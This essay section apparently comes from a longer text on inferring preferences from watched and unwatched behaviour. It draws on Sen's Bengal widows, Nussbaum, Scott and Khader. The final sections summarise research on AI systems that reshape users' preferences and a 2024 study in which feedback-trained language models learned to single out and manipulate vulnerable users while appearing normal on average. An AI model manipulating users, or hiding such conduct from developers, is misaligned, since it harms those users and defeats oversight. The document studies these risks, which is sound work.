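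The lack of consent is a more serious objection. Counting anonymous adults at a shop entrance reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but a system that learns individual preferences needs a record tied to a particular person, often of what they do in private. The case for the supermarket study therefore doesn't extend to such a system. People also cannot refuse observation they don't know about. If the office secretly linked the private replies to names, staff who had declined because they felt safe would be exposed to the manager they had hoped not to displease.

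Discovery would also damage later data, as the Snowden disclosures appear to have done with records of what people read online. Suppose the office staff learn that someone has been reading their private replies, and private acceptance rises from 30 to 50 percent while acceptance in front of the manager stays at 60. The gap between the two conditions shrinks from 30 points to 10. A learner that still used this gap to measure pressure would infer that pressure had fallen by two thirds, when in fact the staff no longer trusted that their replies were private. The replies collected before the discovery would still be informative, but the office could not repeat the measurement, and an honest researcher who came later would meet the same distrust.

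People could instead agree in advance to occasional observation without knowing the dates. This respects consent better, but even a small chance of being watched can deter people who fear great harm. Researchers could also record first, ask permission afterward and delete the record of anyone who refuses. Refusals would probably skew the remaining data, as with chatbot users who decline to share their conversations, and people who had been asked once would expect to be recorded again.

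## Preferences shaped by subordination: Amartya Sen's example of the Bengal widows

A private reply or an anonymous exit can show what people want only if they have wishes they would act on when nobody is watching. The economist Amartya Sen doubted that people who have had little power for years always have such wishes. One of his best-known examples comes from Bengal, where a famine killed perhaps three million people in 1943.

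The following year, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people in Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal published the results in 1949 as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Sen picked out the answers of people who had lost a husband or wife, and discussed them in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985):

| How people described their health | Widowers | Widows |
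|---|---|---|
| "Ill" or "indifferent" | 48.5% | 2.5% |
| "Indifferent" only | 45.6% | 0% |

A learner that took these answers at face value would infer that widowers were about nineteen times as likely as widows to need a doctor. But widows usually had less property than widowers and little chance of remarrying, so there was no obvious reason for them to be so much healthier.

Sen's explanation was that people with little power may stop noticing what they lack. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) describes how deprived people may get used to inequality, see no prospect of change and come to regard the existing order as legitimate. Wanting only what seems possible also spares them disappointment. Measures of happiness or satisfied desire then barely reflect their deprivation, although they are as badly fed as before.

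Sen supports this with data on deaths, which don't depend on anyone's willingness to complain. India would have had about 30 million more women in the 1980s if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. This is strong evidence that Indian women suffered neglect they seldom protested, but it does not establish that the widows of Singur were ill.

### Other explanations for the widows' answers

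The widows may have known how ill they were and told the interviewer that they were well. A widow who lived with her husband's family depended on people who might already have thought her a burden, and some of them may have been listening during the interview.

She may also have answered honestly by a different standard. "Ill" has a fairly clear meaning, but whether health is "indifferent" depends on how a person expects to feel. After a famine, a woman who compared herself with her neighbors might have thought her health normal. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) compared older people's ratings of their own health with objective signs of disability and illness, and found that region affected how women perceived their health. So standards do seem to differ between groups, though not necessarily because of differences in power.

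People can be unaware of an illness without being resigned to it. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of illness with their diagnostic test results and found that the reports greatly understated hypertension and lung disease. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so even someone with high expectations and complete freedom to complain could miss it.

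The two groups may also have differed in age and health. Jensen's *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* reports that about 55 percent of Indian women over 60 are widows, while only about 15 percent of men that age are widowers, partly because husbands are on average six years older than their wives. If healthier widowers also remarried more often, the remaining widowers would be older and sicker than the widows. This could explain part of the gap at Singur, but it is unlikely to explain all of a nineteenfold difference.

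Later surveys show a similar pattern by wealth. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, richer Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although the poor have higher mortality. Sen's theory would explain this, but so would the fact that richer people see more doctors and therefore receive more diagnoses.

*In general, how do you feel today?* partly defends self-reports on the grounds that people's perception of their health largely determines whether they seek treatment. A clinic could therefore use the widows' answers to predict how many would come, but a government deciding where to build the clinic would need to examine the widows medically.

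### Adaptive preferences and hidden transcripts

Adaptive preferences are preferences that adjust to what a person can get. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated them in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. For Elster, the problem is how the preference arose. The fox stopped wanting the grapes without noticing the change, unlike someone who deliberately cultivates simpler tastes.

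Sen cares more about what such a preference conceals, and judges how well people live partly by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, goes further and uses a list of central human capabilities to decide which preferences are a poor basis for policy. She gives three examples from India:

- Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it.
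- Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work. She didn't protest, and it did not seem to her that anyone was wronging her.
- Women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy.

Only the village women failed to recognize their deprivation. Vasanti felt hers keenly, but it had not occurred to her that she had a right to better treatment. A learner that asked Vasanti whether she was suffering might have got an accurate answer, but it would have missed a serious problem if it had asked the village women the same question.

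The political scientist James Scott doubted that subordinate people generally accept their position. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguished the "public transcript", what the weak and the powerful say and do in front of each other, from the "hidden transcript", what the weak say when the powerful can't hear them. One of his examples is Aggy, an enslaved cook in the American South, whose master beat her daughter. Aggy kept silent until he left, then furiously told the family's governess that a day of reckoning was coming for white people.

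In Scott's account, subordination makes the penalty in the additive model large but leaves u unchanged, whereas in Sen's account it changes u. Suppose a kiln worker seldom asks for equal pay when the supervisor can hear. If, like the union worker, she wants it but fears a penalty, she will ask more often when he can't hear, which reveals the wish she was hiding. If she has learned from years of refusals not to want it, she will ask just as seldom. Observing her without the supervisor then gives an accurate estimate of what she wants now, but her subordination has changed what she wants.

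Equal rates could also mean that she doesn't believe the supervisor has gone, so a learner needs other evidence:

| Evidence | If she is hiding her view | If her preference has adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with workers she trusts | She complains about the pay | She seldom mentions it |
| Small covert acts, such as working slowly | Frequent | Rare |
| The supervisor loses the power to punish her | She asks for more almost at once | She asks later or never |
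| She learns that another kiln pays women equally | Her friends hear nothing new | She begins to complain to them |

None of these signs is conclusive. A hungry worker may steal food without any grievance about wages, and a worker who has always known about the other kiln may still have given up hope. Many people probably do some of both. Nussbaum herself notes that oppressed women often speak very differently to people they trust, and cites Scott's earlier work.

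The evidence from the village in Andhra Pradesh is hard to interpret. After a government program encouraged the women to think about their conditions, they began to protect their food from flies and to press local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum takes this as a change in what they wanted, but they may have wanted water all along and now felt safe to ask. When she asked what had changed most, they replied together that they were cleaner, which may have been what they thought a visitor interested in the program wanted to hear. Their continued demands on officials are better evidence of what they wanted, because protesting takes effort and risks annoying people with power over them.

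Scott allowed that people might really come to accept domination if they were isolated and closely watched. A learner would then have no private conversations to study, and the surveillance that prevented them might also have helped change people's minds.

Preferences formed under deprivation may persist after the deprivation ends. Nussbaum discusses the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a man who grew up poor in the Depression and became wealthy, but still ate stale bread and bought second-hand clothes. The bargaining players similarly went on rejecting low offers after the training ended.

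### Who may call a preference adaptive

If outsiders can dismiss a woman's wishes as adaptive, they can also dismiss anything she says in her own defense. The philosopher Serene Khader examines this danger in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). In later work, she describes three mistakes outsiders make. They mistake a lack of options for a fault in someone's mind, overlook trade-offs, and confuse an unfamiliar way of life with a deprived one. For example, a woman who eats last may want more food but value her relatives' support even more. Her judgment may be sound, and changing it would leave her just as hungry and less secure.

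Nussbaum replies that refusing to criticize any existing preference does not leave people free, because intimidation and custom may already have shaped their wishes. If no existing preference could be criticized, Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay would be a reason to keep paying her less. Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by demanding that people have certain options without requiring them to use them. She adds that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not choose to go back to their old way of life. This is only partly reassuring, because people who have been successfully persuaded tend to be glad of it, whatever they were persuaded of.

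Khader keeps the concept but proposes that outsiders treat a suspected adaptive preference as a reason to talk with the person about what would help, not as permission to overrule her. This seems the better rule for a learner too, because the learner can easily be wrong. An assistant that suspected Jayamma had resigned herself to unequal pay could tell her what other kilns paid and offer to help her raise the matter. If it demanded equal pay in her name, she could lose her job.

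### Which behavior should count

The usual argument for trusting unobserved behavior is that no one can reward or punish it. Brandt proposed a more demanding test, in which a desire is rational if it would survive repeated reflection on the facts, free from the influence of other people's prestige, rewards and punishments. Nussbaum objects that this procedure is less neutral than Brandt claimed, because it favors independence and counts strong concern about other people's attitudes as a mistake. But people also learn from others to hate cruelty and care about justice, so a procedure that removed everything learned that way would remove too much.

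People can still face pressure when the powerful party can't hear them. Scott pointed out that subordinate groups police their own members, for instance by shunning strikebreakers. Penney's theory of conformity suggests that people may follow a group's norms even when alone.

Others would give more weight to what people do when they may be held accountable. Someone who writes cruel comments anonymously may be ashamed of them and want an assistant to help them behave as they do under their own name. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Nussbaum also discusses, based social choice on people's preferences but excluded those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they were sincere.

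Psychologists have found some evidence that accountability improves judgment under certain conditions. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to justify a decision to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to adopt them. A worker usually knows what the manager thinks of unions, so accountability is a poor reason to trust what the worker does in front of the manager.

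A third position gives neither watched nor unwatched behavior special authority. Bernheim and Rangel's rule takes this position by ranking two options only when a person's choices between them never conflict. This protects people from a learner arbitrarily choosing which evidence to use, but the rule often gives no guidance. It also fails to detect adaptation, because the kiln worker who has stopped wanting equal pay makes the same choices whether watched or not.

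The most defensible choice may depend on why the behavior differs. There is good reason to discount what someone does in front of an employer for fear of losing a job, but not what they do to keep a promise to friends. Behavior alone doesn't show which influences are legitimate, so somebody has to judge.

### When the learner changes the preference

An AI system may become one of these influences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its designers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. It finds that calming her health worries works better than encouraging her to change her diet, and she ends up content with fast food.

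In another example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. His original self rates this at −100, but it turns him into someone who rates each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. What the AI should do depends on whose evaluation its designers tell it to maximize:

| Evaluation the AI maximizes | What it does if Bob starts as his original self |
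|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Only changes that every possible Bob rates at least as highly as having no AI | Leaves him alone |

The third rule looks safe here, but if Bob already believed in conspiracies, it would hold him to those beliefs even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either allows objectionable influence or is so cautious that the AI may never act. Their examples are simple and assume that the AI has access to every reward function. Real systems have much less information, which makes it harder to choose an objective.

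Subordination adds a difficulty for one of the cautious objectives, which evaluates the AI by the preferences people would have developed without the AI. For Jayamma, those are the preferences that her work at the kiln would have produced, so an assistant designed not to change them would also preserve her employer's influence on them.

The last rule in the table works better for the village in Andhra Pradesh. If the women were indifferent to clean water before the program, helping them get it would make none of their possible selves worse off by their own standards. But if an earlier self believed that women ought to earn less, the rule would forbid the AI to persuade her otherwise, because it gives every possible self a veto, including one shaped by unjust treatment.

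Satisfaction scores are not a reliable guide to what a person prefers. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person would prefer the AI to leave them alone, both before and after being influenced, but gives higher scores to everything afterward. An AI that maximizes the sum of satisfaction at each moment would therefore influence the person anyway. Sen similarly objected to measuring welfare by happiness, since lowering people's expectations can raise the score without improving anything else.

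People can also reach opposite judgments about situations described by the same numbers. Bob's numbers could describe a student who hates mathematics until a teacher gets them through the first month, and most people would welcome that influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a problem may not reveal which preferences should count.

A later experiment suggests that this danger can arise in practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. A developer who checked only average behavior could miss this. People used to deferring to others might be among those manipulated.

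### Agreed norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that designers make an AI system follow norms suited to its role, rather than treat preferences as the target. The people the system affects would negotiate these norms. Preferences would still help an assistant serve a particular user, but would not define good assistance. A good assistant would help people make informed choices and let their values develop without manipulating them. Such a norm would forbid Alice's assistant from talking her out of her worries just to raise its score.

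Negotiation has its own problem with power, which Sen's work on households makes clear. He argues that a person tends to get a worse deal if they would be worse off should cooperation break down, or if they attach less value to their own well-being. Sen gives only the direction of these effects, but a standard bargaining formula by John Nash can illustrate them. It picks the division that maximizes the product of what each side gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose a husband and wife are dividing 10 units of food:

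| Situation | Husband | Wife |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has anything to fall back on | 5 | 5 |
| He has 4 units to fall back on | 7 | 3 |
| The same, and she counts a quarter of his share as her own interest | 8 | 2 |
| Neither has anything to fall back on, but she still counts a quarter of his share | 6.7 | 3.3 |

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* anticipates part of this objection by suggesting that an agreement may be fair only if the parties start from a fair bargaining position, or if nobody could reasonably reject its terms. Equal starting positions may not be enough, since the wife in the last row still accepts a third of the food. She may be generous, or she may have learned to put herself last, and the division alone does not reveal which. The stricter test requires somebody to judge on her behalf whether she could reasonably reject the terms, which brings back Khader's worry about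 outsiders.

*Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), by Sydney Levine and colleagues, builds on the proposal and suggests that AI systems use quick approximations of the agreements that rational parties would reach. Hypothetical negotiation would then take less computation, but the system would still need to decide whether to represent the wife as she is or as she would be if she had never learned to put herself last.

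Changing people's circumstances may do more than refining the negotiation. Sen observes that inequality between the sexes is greater in Indian regions where women seldom earn money outside the home. Haryana, where few women had such earnings, had 87 women for every 100 men, while Kerala, where more did, had 103. The two states differ in many other ways, so earnings may explain only part of the gap. But a woman with her own wage has something to fall back on, and her family is more likely to recognize her contribution. Sen thinks paid work can also change how she sees her own interests. If it does, a learner that modeled her before she took the job would need to elicit her preferences again.
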